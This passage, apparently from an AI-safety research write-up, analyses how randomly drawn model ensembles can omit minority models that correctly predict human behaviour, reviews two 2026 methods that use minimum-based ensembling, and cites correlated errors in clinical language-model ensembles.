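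An ensemble can easily leave out every model that correctly predicts the human would never take a certain action. Suppose such models hold 10% of the weight. Five models drawn at random in proportion to their weights would include none of them 59% of the time, and 50 models would include none 0.5% of the time. If such models hold only 0.1% of the weight, an ensemble needs about 4,600 models to have a 99% chance of including one. The full method would keep such a model even if no other model made the same prediction, as long as its weight passed the threshold set by α. Real ensembles are probably worse than random draws, because networks with the same design and data tend to generalise alike.

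Two recent methods use parts of the idea. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the rescaled minimum as one way to combine language models, and identifies max-divergence as the quantity this combination minimises. Sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts at once and favours the promising ones, could help an imitator whose actions are whole commands or programs. But a pessimistic imitator would also need the sum of the minimum probabilities before rescaling, because that sum determines how often it asks for help. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble's reward estimates instead of its action probabilities. This discourages a policy from producing outputs that only some models rate highly, but it doesn't bound the likelihood ratio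 between the policy and a human.

The members of an ensemble also have to disagree when they are wrong, because an imitator that relies on their disagreement has little reason to ask for help when they agree. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, all three members of an ensemble gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of questions on average. Giving them retrieved documents raised this to 6.5%, and the ensemble of frontier models reached 9.0%.
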